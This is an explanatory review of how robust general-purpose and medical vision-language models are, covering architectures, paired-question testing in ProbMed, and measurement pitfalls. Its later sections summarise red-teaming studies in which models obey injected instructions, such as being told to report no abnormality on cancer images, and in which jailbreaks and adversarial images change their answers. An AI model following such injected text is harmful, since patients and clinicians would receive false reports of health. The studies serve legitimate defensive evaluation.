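# Robustness of general-purpose and medical vision-language models, and how much specialisation helps

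## The two kinds of model and what robustness means

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can give it a chest X-ray and ask whether the lungs look clear. General-purpose models learn from broad data, much of it from the web. Medical models are trained, or further trained, on scans, microscope slides, and the reports and questions that go with them. Anyone who relies on such a model in a clinic needs it to be robust, meaning that its answers hold when something irrelevant changes, such as the phrasing of the question or the sharpness of the scan. Published experiments give conflicting results on whether medical training provides this robustness.

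### How the models work

Most current vision-language models have the same three parts. Chen, Varma and colleagues (2024), in *CheXagent*, describe a chest X-ray model from Stanford University as a chain of functions, which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$y = L(C(E(x_{image})),\ x_{text})$$

Here E is the image encoder, C the connector, L the language model and y the answer.

The image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into lists of numbers. Developers usually train it on a very large number of captioned images, adjusting it until the numbers for each image are close to those for its own caption and far from those for other captions. CLIP and SigLIP, two encoders that come up throughout this subject, both learned this way. Such an encoder will probably capture what captions tend to mention and represent other details less reliably, which is a concern when the important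 detail is a faint line at the edge of a lung.

The connector is a small component that converts the encoder's output into a format the language model can use. In the later version of CheXagent, it expands each list from 1,024 numbers to 2,560. The language model takes the converted image and the question and generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In MedGemma, Google's medical model, each image becomes 256 tokens.

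The language model receives the X-ray as a few hundred items in a sequence that also contains the question. This design doesn't force the answer to depend more on the image than on the words. A model can learn that a certain style of question usually gets a "yes", and then rephrasing the question can change its answer about the same image.

### How developers make a medical model

LLaVA-Med, which Microsoft researchers published in June 2023, is the simplest case. Li, Wong and colleagues (2023) started from LLaVA, a general-purpose model with a CLIP encoder and a language model of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They first trained the model to reproduce the captions of 600,000 figures from biomedical papers, adjusting only the connector. They then adjusted the connector and the language model together, using question-and-answer dialogues that GPT-4 had written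 about 60,000 further images. GPT-4 was given only the captions and the sentences in the papers that mentioned the figures, and was instructed to write as if it could see the images. The encoder stayed unchanged throughout, and training took about 15 hours on eight graphics processors.

On a test of 193 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, the original LLaVA scored 36.1. The score fell to 23.3 after the caption stage, even though that stage added medical data, and rose to 50.2 only after training on the dialogues. The caption stage contains a single type of request (describe this image), so the model probably became worse at doing anything else.

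CheXagent reads only chest X-rays. The first version, from January 2024, has 8 billion parameters, builds on the language model Mistral-7B and was trained on about 6 million question-answer pairs. Chen and colleagues replaced most of the parts in a later revision. They took Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and trained it further on clinical notes, scientific articles and general text. They also adapted a SigLIP encoder with about a million image-text pairs and joined it to the language model with a new connector. The assembled model has 3.1 billion parameters and was trained on 8.5 million examples from 32 public datasets, covering 35 tasks. The researchers wrote ten question templates by hand for each task and drew from these to build the examples. The templates provide some variety in phrasing, though surely less than clinicians in a hospital would produce.

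Google released MedGemma on 20 May 2025, in a version with 4 billion parameters that reads images and a text-only version with 27 billion. It is based on Gemma 3, a general-purpose model of the same two sizes. In the *MedGemma Technical Report*, Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2025) adapted both the image encoder and the language model of the 4-billion version. They tuned the encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, mixed into its original training data at a weight of 2% to preserve its existing abilities. Of these pairs, 32.6 million are small patches of microscope slides and about 231,000 are chest X-rays. They then trained the language model to work with the altered encoder, with medical images at a weight of 10%. Finally, they trained the model to imitate a larger one and applied reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

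A 27-billion-parameter version that reads images followed on 9 July 2025. On the same day, according to the *MedGemma 1 model card*, Google fixed a fault in the smaller model. The model's vocabulary had lacked the end-of-image token, which slightly lowered performance on tasks with images. Any test that used a copy from before that date therefore used the faulty model.

All of this is fine-tuning, meaning further training of a network that has already learned something. In full fine-tuning, every weight in the chosen part can change, as in the second stage of training LLaVA-Med's language model. This takes a lot of memory and can overwrite old abilities. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less memory. It keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the network computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds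 about 16.8 million numbers; with a rank of eight, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% of that. Deleting the correction restores the old model exactly. Google's *MedGemma* page for developers suggests LoRA for adapting the model to a particular use, and says developers can tune the language model alone or the encoder as well.

### Why specialisation might help, and why it might not

Developers of medical models argue that medical images look nothing like those on the web. Li and colleagues wrote that a general assistant may respond to a scan as a layperson would, declining to answer or making something up. Sellergren and colleagues went further, saying that generic models can lack the ability to reason about medical data "in a robust way". Their accuracy figures show a large benefit from specialisation. In grading eye disease from retinal photographs, Gemma 3 4B scored 14.4% and MedGemma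 4B scored 64.9%. On microscope patches, the scores were 37.1% and 69.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger commercial model, scored 42.7%.

*Position* (Wasi, 2026) makes a more sweeping argument that medicine needs specialised systems as a matter of principle. Its three axioms are that medical errors do far more harm than errors elsewhere, that medical data are scarce and mixed, and that clinicians can only use a system they can interpret. In the formal argument, a generalist that handles T tasks with accuracy P<sub>g</sub>, at a loss of C per error, has risk T(1 − P<sub>g</sub>)C. A specialist that handles one task with accuracy P<sub>s</sub> has risk (1 − P<sub>s</sub>)C. Wasi lets C grow towards infinity and concludes that the generalist becomes untenable.

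The algebra does not support this. C appears in both risks and cancels, so the ratio between them is T(1 − P<sub>g</sub>)/(1 − P<sub>s</sub>) however serious an error is. T appears only because the ratio compares a generalist doing T tasks with a specialist doing one. Suppose a hospital has ten tasks, and the generalist is right 90% of the time and each specialist 95%. Wasi's ratio makes the generalist 20 times as risky as one specialist. But the hospital would need ten specialists to cover the same tasks, and the generalist is only twice as risky as all ten together. That remaining difference comes from assuming that specialists are more accurate, which is the point in dispute.

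Wasi also cites cases, including one on robustness in which a pathology version of CLIP was 23% more accurate than the ordinary version on corrupted images of bone tumours. Wasi describes the paper's aim as conceptual, without exhaustive testing. It is also unclear which models the argument favours, because Wasi wants a separate module for each clinical task, and by that standard LLaVA-Med and MedGemma are generalists too.

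One practical argument against specialised medical models is their cost. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?*, compared general and medical models from the CLIP and LLaVA families, scoring diagnosis on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On chest X-rays, the general CLIP model scored 54.1 before tuning and 85.7 after light LoRA tuning on X-rays. BiomedCLIP, a medical CLIP model, scored 72.5, but without that tuning, so the comparison doesn't show that collecting medical data for years was unnecessary. MedCLIP, another medical model, reached 90.4 with the same tuning as CLIP, which suggests that earlier medical training still helped on chest X-rays.

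*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) recounts a louder version of the dispute, which broke out in 2026 over text-only tools for doctors. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared two specialised products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the general models performed better. Peer reviewers objected that those models might have been trained on the benchmark questions. The team added 100 questions based on real physicians' queries and had physicians rank the answers without knowing their source; the general models still ranked higher. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and asked for a retraction, UpToDate called the sample small and impossible to reproduce, and Oermann stood by the study. A later preprint ranked OpenEvidence first, but the company had helped to collect its data and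 had paid the physicians who judged the answers. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who took no part in the study, told Spichak that large general models often beat smaller bespoke ones, but that this kind of ranking favours fluent writing.

None of those tools was reading scans, so the episode is weak evidence about images. Like most of the arguments made beforehand on either side, it also concerns accuracy rather than robustness. A model can answer medical questions more accurately and still be less robust. Google says in MedGemma's model card that the model's training "may make it more sensitive to the specific prompt used than Gemma 3". The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), on the model's 4-billion-parameter successor, adds that changing the prompt sometimes changed benchmark results significantly, and that the developers had searched by hand for prompts that worked well. Published scores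 of this type therefore reflect favourably worded prompts.

### Four kinds of change

Calling a model "robust" means little without naming the change it should withstand. Four kinds of change matter here, and the right response differs between them.

The mildest change to the input is rewording the question. "Is there a pleural effusion?" and "Does this X-ray show fluid around the lung?" mean the same thing, so a model should give the same answer to both. A tester can check this without knowing the correct answer.

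Misleading or hostile text is different because it pushes the model towards a wrong or unsafe response. A user may say that an abnormal scan looks normal to them, or an attacker may insert an instruction to ignore the safety rules. The question and the image still determine the correct answer, and the model has to give that answer or, with some hostile instructions, refuse.

Degraded images come from motion, noise, poor contrast or heavy compression. Here there is a complication that tests do not always respect. Mild blur should leave the answer alone, but enough blur really does remove a small fracture from the picture, and beyond that point a steady "yes, fracture" is a bad sign. (An attacker can also alter pixels on purpose, which makes a tampered image partly a degraded one and partly a hostile one.)

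Unfamiliar data are unaltered images from a hospital, population or imaging method that the training did not cover. Testers compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar collections, but the unfamiliar one may simply be harder. Studies also differ in what they count as unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues kept one public collection of chest X-rays out of CheXagent's training and counted it as unfamiliar, while Zhong and colleagues reserved the term for a whole type of image, such as pathology slides for a model trained on X-rays.

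### Measuring steadiness

The usual measure is the accuracy drop. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered images and neutral questions; subtract the accuracy on altered input, and the result is the drop, in percentage points. Dividing the drop by clean accuracy gives the relative drop. These sound interchangeable, and they are not. Take three imaginary models on a multiple-choice test:

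| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on altered input | Accuracy drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 22% |
| B | 50% | 36% | 14 points | 28% |
| C | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 10% |

From best to worst, the models rank C, B, A by accuracy drop, C, A, B by relative drop, and A, C, B by remaining accuracy. Someone could therefore present B as more robust than A by quoting the accuracy drop, or A as more robust than B by quoting either of the other measures. A hospital would presumably choose A because it is still right most often after the damage, even though it loses the most percentage points.

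The drop in accuracy also favours weak models. If a test has as many "yes" cases as "no" cases, guessing scores 50%, so a model with a clean accuracy of 52% has little room to fall. A small drop then reflects how little the model used even the clean images.

The extreme case is a model that always answers "no". On 1,000 X-rays of which 100 show pneumonia, it scores 90% but misses every patient with pneumonia. Its accuracy drop is zero under any change to the input, including rephrased questions, false information in the prompt and blurred images.

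Something close to this happens in practice. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) showed LLaVA-Med 50 X-rays with pneumonia and 50 without, and asked about them in six wordings. It got 50 right with each wording, which made it the steadiest of the study's four models on accuracy alone. The researchers also computed F1, a score that combines how many true cases a model finds with how often its positive answers are correct. F1 was 0 for the two multiple-choice wordings, which at 50% accuracy means that the model never chose pneumonia. It was 67 when the question was simply whether the image contained pneumonia, which means that the model found it in every patient. All 100 answers therefore reversed between those wordings, while accuracy stayed the same. A test of robustness has to look at individual answers, and at sick and healthy cases separately,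 before treating stable accuracy as a good sign.

### Why matched pairs are better evidence

If a medical model with 4 billion parameters changes its answers more often than a large commercial one, the cause might be its medical training, its size, its age, or how much effort its developer put into training it to handle odd questions. The comparison cannot separate these causes, although the result may be just what a buyer wants to know.

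Testing a matched pair, meaning a medical model and the general-purpose model it came from, rules out most other explanations for a difference in their scores. In Google's model card, medical training raised the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's score on MedQA, a set of written medical exam questions, from 50.7% to 64.4%. The general-purpose 27-billion-parameter model scored 74.9%, so size helped more than medical training on that test. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection, medical training raised the small model's F1 from 32.6 to 48.1, while the larger general-purpose model scored only 26.2. Comparing MedGemma 4B with Gemma 3 27B would therefore understate the benefit of medical training on MedQA and overstate it on CheXpert.

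Real pairs of general-purpose and medical models are not perfectly matched. Sellergren and colleagues built MedGemma from an earlier Gemma 3 checkpoint, not from the finished, instruction-following Gemma 3 that testers usually compare it with. They repeated the final stages of training with medical data added, so the two models share a starting point but neither was built from the other. McLaughlin and colleagues paired LLaVA 1.6 with LLaVA-Med 1.5. CheXagent has no general-purpose counterpart because its makers combined a text-only language model with a separately adapted vision encoder, so every comparison between it and a general-purpose model is of the looser kind.

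Most published robustness tests used earlier models than those now available. McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), for example, tested Gemma 3, the first MedGemma, LLaVA and LLaVA-Med. MedGemma 2 came out on 3 December 2026, and Mohta and Golden's *Introducing MedGemma 2* (2026) describes it as Google's most advanced open model for health. According to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026), it builds on Gemma 4, and its small version scores 82.3% on MedQA, against 69.1% for its predecessor. Gemma 4 and MedGemma 2 are therefore Google's current open pair of general-purpose and medical models. The commercial models in Oermann's comparison also have successors already.

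## True and false findings in pairs: CheXagent in the ProbMed test

CheXagent reads only chest X-rays, so if narrow medical training makes models more dependable, CheXagent's results should show that. In *Worse than Random?*, Yan, He and colleagues (2024) compared it with eleven other models on ProbMed, a test they built from yes/no questions about medical images. CheXagent was better than GPT-4o at telling whether a chest X-ray was abnormal, but much worse at most other tasks.

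### How the test works

ProbMed pairs a question about a real finding with a question about an invented one. In one example, an X-ray shows thickening of the lining around the lungs in the upper and middle lung fields. A model correctly answers yes when asked about thickening there, but it also answers yes when asked about the lower lung fields, where there is none. A test with only the first question would mark the model correct.

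The 6,303 images are X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans of the abdomen, brain, chest and spine. Yan and colleagues took 4,543 of them from MedICaT, a collection of captioned figures from biomedical papers, and 1,760 from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays. GPT-4 extracted the findings and their locations from the captions. For ChestX-ray14, a program turned the boxes drawn around abnormalities into phrases such as "lower left". The researchers generated 57,132 questions, about nine per image, on the type of scan, the organ, whether anything is abnormal, which condition is present and where it is. They made the invented versions by swapping in a random scan type, organ, condition or location. Two reviewers with medical training checked 1,090 of the questions and judged 97.79% of them to be sound.

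A model gets credit only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly, and its paired accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. Random guessing gives 50% on single questions but ½ × ½ = 25% on pairs. Always answering yes also gives 50% on single questions, but 0% on pairs.

Paired accuracy therefore penalises a model for favouring either answer. Suppose a model confirms a share *t* of true findings and rejects a share *r* of invented ones. Its average accuracy on single questions is (*t* + *r*)/2, and if its errors are independent, its paired accuracy is *t* × *r*. A model that confirms 60% and rejects 60% gets 36% of pairs right. One that confirms 95% and rejects 25% has the same average of 60% but gets 24% of pairs right.

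ProbMed detects answers that stay the same when the correct answer changes. This is the opposite of a robustness failure, so ProbMed is not quite a test of robustness. Tests of rewording, which other researchers have run on CheXagent, can miss such answers.

### The twelve-model comparison

The results are from 2024, and all of these models are now old. Yan and colleagues also wrote invented counterparts for 118 questions from VQA-RAD, an older set of questions about radiology images. The table gives the percentage correct on single questions and on pairs.

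| Model | Kind | ProbMed, single | ProbMed, pairs | VQA-RAD, single | VQA-RAD, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | general | 76.31 | 55.60 | 69.91 | 55.08 |
| GPT-4V | general | 75.70 | 55.28 | 58.47 | 33.89 |
| Gemini Pro | general | 75.08 | 55.08 | 63.13 | 44.91 |
| RadFM | medical | 67.70 | 41.00 | 67.79 | 38.98 |
| LLaVA-Med 1.5 | medical | 68.41 | 40.19 | 48.30 | 15.25 |
| Med-Flamingo | medical | 64.13 | 35.66 | 61.01 | 25.42 |
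| BiomedGPT | medical | 60.14 | 33.34 | 56.35 | 17.79 |
| CheXagent | medical | 58.70 | 30.61 | 55.50 | 21.18 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | general | 59.82 | 27.67 | 66.10 | 46.61 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | general | 56.02 | 24.96 | 44.06 | 8.47 |
| LLaVA 1 | general | 55.82 | 19.30 | 62.28 | 25.42 |
| LLaVA-Med 1 | medical | 52.26 | 17.90 | 43.22 | 3.38 |

On ProbMed, CheXagent fell from 58.70% to 30.61% and GPT-4o from 76.31% to 55.60%. The researchers estimate that guessing would score 32.13%, which is above 25% because some questions have no partner. So CheXagent did slightly worse than guessing overall.

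The images and questions were the same in both columns and only the scoring became stricter, so CheXagent's larger fall (28 points, against 21 for GPT-4o) does not show that it is the more fragile model. Random guessing would produce a fall of 25 points. If each model had made independent errors at the same rate on true and invented findings, CheXagent's average would have given a paired score of about 34% and GPT-4o's about 58%, which are falls of 24 and 18 points. Most of the difference between the two falls therefore comes from GPT-4o's higher starting point, which makes the paired score more informative than the fall.

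On VQA-RAD, CheXagent's accuracy fell by 34.32 points when it had to get both questions in a pair right, and GPT-4o's fell by 14.83. The percentages work out to 25 pairs in which CheXagent got both questions right, 81 in which it got exactly one right and 12 in which it got neither. For GPT-4o, the counts are 65, 35 and 18. Getting exactly one right usually means giving the same answer to a question and its opposite, and CheXagent apparently did this in about two-thirds of the pairs.

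Neither general-purpose nor medical models did consistently better in the table. The three commercial general-purpose models led on ProbMed, but five of the six medical models beat all three open general-purpose ones. On the VQA-RAD pairs, the general-purpose MiniGPT-v2 beat every medical model. The LLaVA results, which come closest to matched comparisons, are also mixed. LLaVA-Med 1 did slightly worse than LLaVA 1 on the ProbMed pairs and far worse on the VQA-RAD pairs, while LLaVA-Med 1.5 beat LLaVA 1.6 on both.

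### Inside and outside chest X-rays

CheXagent's scores vary widely by category and by type of scan, which its total does not show. All figures below are percentages. They are scored on pairs, except for abnormality, where each image has a single question and guessing scores 50%.

| Category | GPT-4o, all images | CheXagent, all images | CheXagent, chest X-ray | CheXagent, chest CT | CheXagent, brain CT |
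|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 97.42 | 37.25 | 53.68 | 6.75 | 11.85 |
| Organ | 69.46 | 33.95 | 39.64 | 72.99 | 0 |
| Abnormality | 61.79 | 73.31 | 76.59 | 50.00 | 47.05 |
| Condition | 29.30 | 28.52 | 42.75 | 18.61 | 12.96 |
| Position | 24.06 | 7.48 | 9.38 | 7.83 | 5.26 |

CheXagent scored highest of the twelve models on abnormality, with 73.31% against GPT-4o's 61.79%, but its lead came entirely from chest X-rays, which account for 1,948 of the 2,251 questions. On the other 303, CheXagent's average, weighted by number of questions, was about 52%, close to guessing, while GPT-4o's was about 60%. On several of the smaller sets CheXagent scored exactly 50%, which is what a model gets by giving every image the same answer.

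GPT-4V had the highest accuracy on questions about conditions, at 35.19%, and CheXagent came third, according to the table in Yan and colleagues (2024), although their text says CheXagent came first. In the conference version of *Worse than Random?*, Yan, He and colleagues (2025) dropped that sentence and correctly claimed the lead only for chest X-rays, where CheXagent scored 42.75% and GPT-4V 39.35%. They put random guessing at 37.59% for those questions, so even in its specialty CheXagent beat chance by only about five points.

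CheXagent is weakest on questions about position. Even on chest X-rays, it averaged 54% on single position questions and got only 9.38% of the pairs right, so it must have mostly given the same answer for the real location and the invented one. A model that confirms a shadow in whichever lung the question mentions doesn't help a radiologist locate it.

The study's title compares the models with random guessing, but that comparison looks unreliable for position questions. Yan and colleagues put guessing at 36.48%, but they also say these questions always come in pairs, so guessing should get both right 25% of the time. Against that baseline, GPT-4o's 24.06% is about as good as guessing rather than much worse. CheXagent's 7.48% is far below either baseline.

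CheXagent failed some questions that a layperson could answer. It got none of the organ pairs right on brain CT, brain MRI or skull X-rays. Its average on single organ questions for brain CT was 23.88%, below the 50% expected from guessing. If all its replies were yes or no, then on about half of these scans it both denied that the image showed a brain and agreed that it showed some other organ. It also failed every pair about the type of scan on all four sets of MRI images. Its training had not prepared it for these questions, but it answered them anyway, so a hospital that used CheXagent would need a separate safeguard to keep the wrong scans from reaching it.

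CheXagent's score of 39.64% on naming the organ in chest X-rays is stranger, because these are the one kind of image it was built for. Its single-question average there was 69.82%, exactly what it would be if CheXagent got at least one question right in every pair. So in the 60% of pairs it failed, it probably answered yes both to the X-ray showing a chest and to it showing, say, an abdomen, or else answered no to both. It almost certainly recognised the chest X-rays. It may have failed because its developers had little reason to train it on this question.

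### Does its knowledge of the chest transfer?

Yan and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same figures. The abstract of an early draft of *Worse than Random?* (2024) says CheXagent's results show that expertise transfers between different types of scan of the same organ. Later versions drop this claim from the abstract but keep it in the body of the paper. The evidence is that CheXagent identified conditions more accurately on chest scans than on scans of other organs, by about 3 points for MRI and 4 for CT.

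The gain on chest MRI is too small to mean anything. ProbMed has only 40 chest MRI images, so CheXagent's 15% corresponds to six images. It would have got five if it had done only as well as on the other organs. It also scored slightly higher on spine MRI (15.43%) than on chest MRI.

The CT gain comes from 548 chest scans, which is a better sample. CheXagent scored 18.61% on these and, weighted by the number of images, about 14.5% on CT scans of other organs. But Gemini Pro, a general-purpose model, had a larger gap in the same direction (4.7 points), and LLaVA-Med 1.5 had one of 3.5 points. So some of CheXagent's gap may be only because the chest CT questions were easier, although GPT-4o's gap was under one point. CheXagent's chest CT score is also below the 25% that guessing gets on pairs, so any transfer was of no practical use.

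The effect is larger for the organ questions. CheXagent recognised the chest in 72.99% of chest CT pairs, against 38.21% for the abdomen, 27.58% for the spine and 0% for the brain. Some transfer from chest X-rays is plausible, because ribs and lungs appear on both X-rays and CT scans. But a model that tended to answer "chest" for any image would produce much the same pattern.

### What else could explain the scores

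CheXagent may have seen some of the test images before. Its developers trained it on public datasets, and ChestX-ray14 is a widely used one. Yan and colleagues do not report checking for overlap. The 1,760 images they took from ChestX-ray14 could account for up to 90% of the abnormality questions on chest X-rays, the category in which CheXagent led. Even if CheXagent never saw those images, training on other X-rays from ChestX-ray14 would have made the dataset's labels and image style familiar. CheXagent's advantage on chest X-rays is probably real, but these figures may well overstate it for a hospital whose X-rays the model has never seen.

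GPT-4o is also surely much larger than either version of CheXagent, although OpenAI has not disclosed its size. OpenAI trained it to handle almost any question, and that broad training may explain more of the gap on naming organs and scan types than any harm from CheXagent's medical training. CheXagent has no general-purpose counterpart, so nobody can separate the two effects.

Among the general-purpose models, GPT-4V also lost marks for refusing to answer. Yan and colleagues analysed its errors on abnormality in images where it had already recognised the organ and the type of scan, and about a third were refusals. ProbMed counts a refusal as a wrong answer, although in a clinic it would usually do less harm than a confident mistake. Gemini Pro almost never refused, and its errors on conditions usually came from accepting an invented one.

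The prompt also had a large effect. When the researchers had LLaVA-Med 1.5 describe the image before answering, its paired accuracy rose from 40.19% to 54.55%, almost level with GPT-4o. The same procedure lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.55 points. Yan and colleagues attribute the open models' weakness to poor visual understanding, and descriptions written by GPT-4o did help those models. But LLaVA-Med got no new visual information from its own description, so it must already have extracted details from the image that it failed to use when answering directly. The researchers did not have CheXagent describe the images first, and its score might also have improved if they had.

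### Where results stand now

The leaderboard on the *ProbMed* code page (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024) includes no model newer than GPT-4o. No one seems to have published paired scores elsewhere for MedGemma or for any general-purpose model from 2025 or 2026.

*MedMax* (Bansal, Israel and colleagues, 2024) used the same questions with looser scoring, counting exact matches with the expected answer and mentioning no pairing. HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, scored 78.7%, LLaVA-Med 1.5 scored 58.5% and GPT-4o scored 48.3%. Yan and colleagues reported 76.31% for GPT-4o on single questions, so a difference in method must account for much of the gap. Exact matching may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. Bansal and colleagues also trained Chameleon, a general-purpose model, on 1.47 million medical examples, and its score rose from 52.8% to 75.8%.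 Those examples included many yes/no questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better reading of scans and how much from practice with the format.

General-purpose models have since become much better at answering other questions about medical images. Mercor, a company that sells data for training AI, tested several 2026 models on MedXpertQA, a public set of difficult medical questions, and on 200 new questions of the same type that it had kept private. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the public set and 64.7% on the private one, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 83.5% and 62.7%. The private scores may be lower because those questions are harder or because the public ones were in the models' training data. Both sets are multiple-choice, so a model can do well by picking the most plausible option. Neither set tests whether a model would reject an invented finding if that were the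 only one it was asked about.

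## Hostile instructions and tampered images: VSF-Med and later attack studies

ProbMed uses neutral questions and unaltered images. *VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) measured how five models respond to hostile text in the question or tampering with the image. The two medical models did better than general-purpose models in all four comparisons that the paper highlights. Several things besides medical training could explain that result, and later studies don't support a general rule that medical models are safer.

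Three terms recur in this work. Prompt injection means inserting an instruction into the model's input so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. A jailbreak is text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. An adversarial image is one whose pixels an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to change the model's answer.

### How VSF-Med scores an attack

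Sadanandan and Behzadan produced over 30,000 altered cases from 5,000 frontal chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, a large research collection of X-rays with their radiology reports. About 3,000 of the cases use hostile text, and the rest use altered images. The text attacks include injected instructions, jailbreaks, requests for private patient details, false medical premises and demands for unjustified certainty. The image changes include noise, added patterns and marks, and hidden data.

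Two judge models, GPT-4o-mini and a version of Claude, scored each answer for eight kinds of harm, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (critical impact):

- obeying an injected instruction
- giving in to a jailbreak
- revealing confidential information
- producing misinformation
- refusing service
- staying under the attack's influence in later answers
- bypassing safety rules
- distorting medical decisions

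The researchers then standardised the scores using z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the judge's score, μ the average score and σ the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. A shift of 0.75 means that attacks raised the average harm score by 0.75 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average answer under attack would be more harmful than about 77% of the answers given without an attack. For a shift of 0.32, the figure is about 63%.

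A shift of 0.75 therefore means that scores rose by 0.75 standard deviations, not that they rose by 0.75 points on the scale from 0 to 4 or that 75% of attacks worked. The rise would be 0.3 points if the standard deviation were 0.4 points, and 0.9 points if it were 1.2. Both would appear in the results as 0.75, although the smaller rise might reflect a slightly worse choice of words and the larger one a real danger to a patient.

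Attacks that kept affecting later answers caused the largest shift, averaging 0.90 across the models. Prompt injection averaged 0.74, safety bypass 0.63 and misinformation 0.31. Jailbreaks through altered images had almost no effect, at 0.06. This may be partly because the researchers chose image changes that reduced the models' ordinary performance by less than 10%. Most of the changes were also generic patterns, whereas later studies did far more damage by calculating pixel changes specifically to mislead a model.

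### Five models, two of them medical

Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a general-purpose model from Meta, had the largest average shift, at 0.75, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o. The other three models were the general-purpose Gemma 3 4B and two medical models, LLaVA-Med and the older 8-billion-parameter CheXagent. The paper shows their averages only on a radar chart, with no figures in the text or appendix, so the medical models can't be ranked exactly.

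The evidence that the medical models are more robust comes from significance tests. Gemma 3 and Llama were more vulnerable to misinformation attacks than CheXagent (p < 0.03). If the models were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. GPT-4o and Llama were more affected by altered images than LLaVA-Med (p < 0.0001).

The misinformation result is weak. Five models make ten pairs, and Sadanandan and Behzadan report nine categories of attack, so there are 90 possible comparisons. Even if all the models were equally vulnerable, about three of the 90 would be likely to have p-values below 0.03 by chance. The researchers mention no correction for multiple comparisons. The result for altered images would remain significant after a strict correction, which would require p below about 0.0006, but it concerns the category in which attacks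 barely worked on average.

Llama's high score is also partly due to how the researchers built the test. They tried candidate text attacks on Llama and kept the ones that changed its output most. Attacks chosen this way will probably work less well on any other model, medical or not. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because one of the judges was a smaller version of it.

The published figures conflict in places. Sadanandan and Behzadan first report an average correlation between the two judges' scores above 0.82 for every kind of harm (1 would be perfect agreement), but later give a range of 0.22 to 0.76. The lowest correlation is for the lasting effects of an attack, the category with the largest shift. They also report that the judges' scores differed by 3.06 to 6.32 points on average, but scores on a scale from 0 to 4 can't differ by more than 4.

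The rule for altered images is also unclear. The researchers used a similarity index on which 1 means identical, but they require a similarity of at least 0.85 in one passage and at most 0.85 in another. The first rule keeps subtle changes that a radiologist would miss, and the second keeps obvious ones that anyone would notice, so readers cannot tell which kind of tampering a result concerns.

### Resistance or incapacity

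Even a sound measurement would not explain why CheXagent and LLaVA-Med were less affected. A model must be able to follow instructions to obey a hostile one. CheXagent was trained on a fixed set of chest X-ray tasks, and it failed simple ProbMed questions that fell outside them. If it ignores an attacker's request because it ignores most unusual requests, it is harder to misuse, but it will also ignore a doctor's request that its developers didn't anticipate. A model can also look resistant because many of its answers were wrong before the attack, which leaves fewer correct answers for the attack to change.

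A fair test would first check that each model can follow a harmless instruction of the same type. It would then count an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly without it. VSF-Med reports neither check. In one of its examples, LLaVA-Med was given an X-ray containing hidden data and placed the tip of a feeding tube vaguely in the right side of the chest, while the reference answer was the lower oesophagus. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the error to the hidden data, but they don't show the model's answer for the unaltered X-ray, which may also have been wrong. Their example of hostile text is more convincing because it includes both answers. The X-ray showed a collapsed right lung, and the model's answer changed from "worse" to "better" when the hostile text was added.

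Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues were more careful about this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025). They tested general-purpose models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and injected instructions telling the models to report nothing wrong. They included only models that could name the organ in at least half of the cases, and measured how often each model missed the cancer before the attack.

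| Model | Missed without attack | Missed under attack | Attack success as reported | Success among cancers first found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% | 48% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% | 86% |

The last column is an estimate, calculated by dividing the reported success rate by the share of cancers the model found without an attack. Reka Core and GPT-4o are level on this estimate. Reka Core looks clearly safer on the reported rate because it missed more cancers before any attack. Claude 3 Opus likewise looks safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the reported rate but not on the estimate. A medical model's low attack success rate needs the same correction before it can be credited to the model's training.

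More capable models aren't always easier to attack, though. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four general-purpose models on 100 clips of surgery and endoscopy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate both without an attack (80%) and under hostile text (45%). The other three fell from 65–74% to 21–26%. When the researchers put false text in the video itself, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes warned that the text didn't match the scene. Such a warning is good evidence of resistance, because the model has to read the false text and compare it with the picture to produce it.

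### MedGemma against commercial models

In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) of the Kyushu Institute of Technology compared MedGemma with three commercial models. They also used 18 images of confirmed cancers, three for each of six types of image. The figures below are the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Injected instructions | Images altered using other models |
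|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% |

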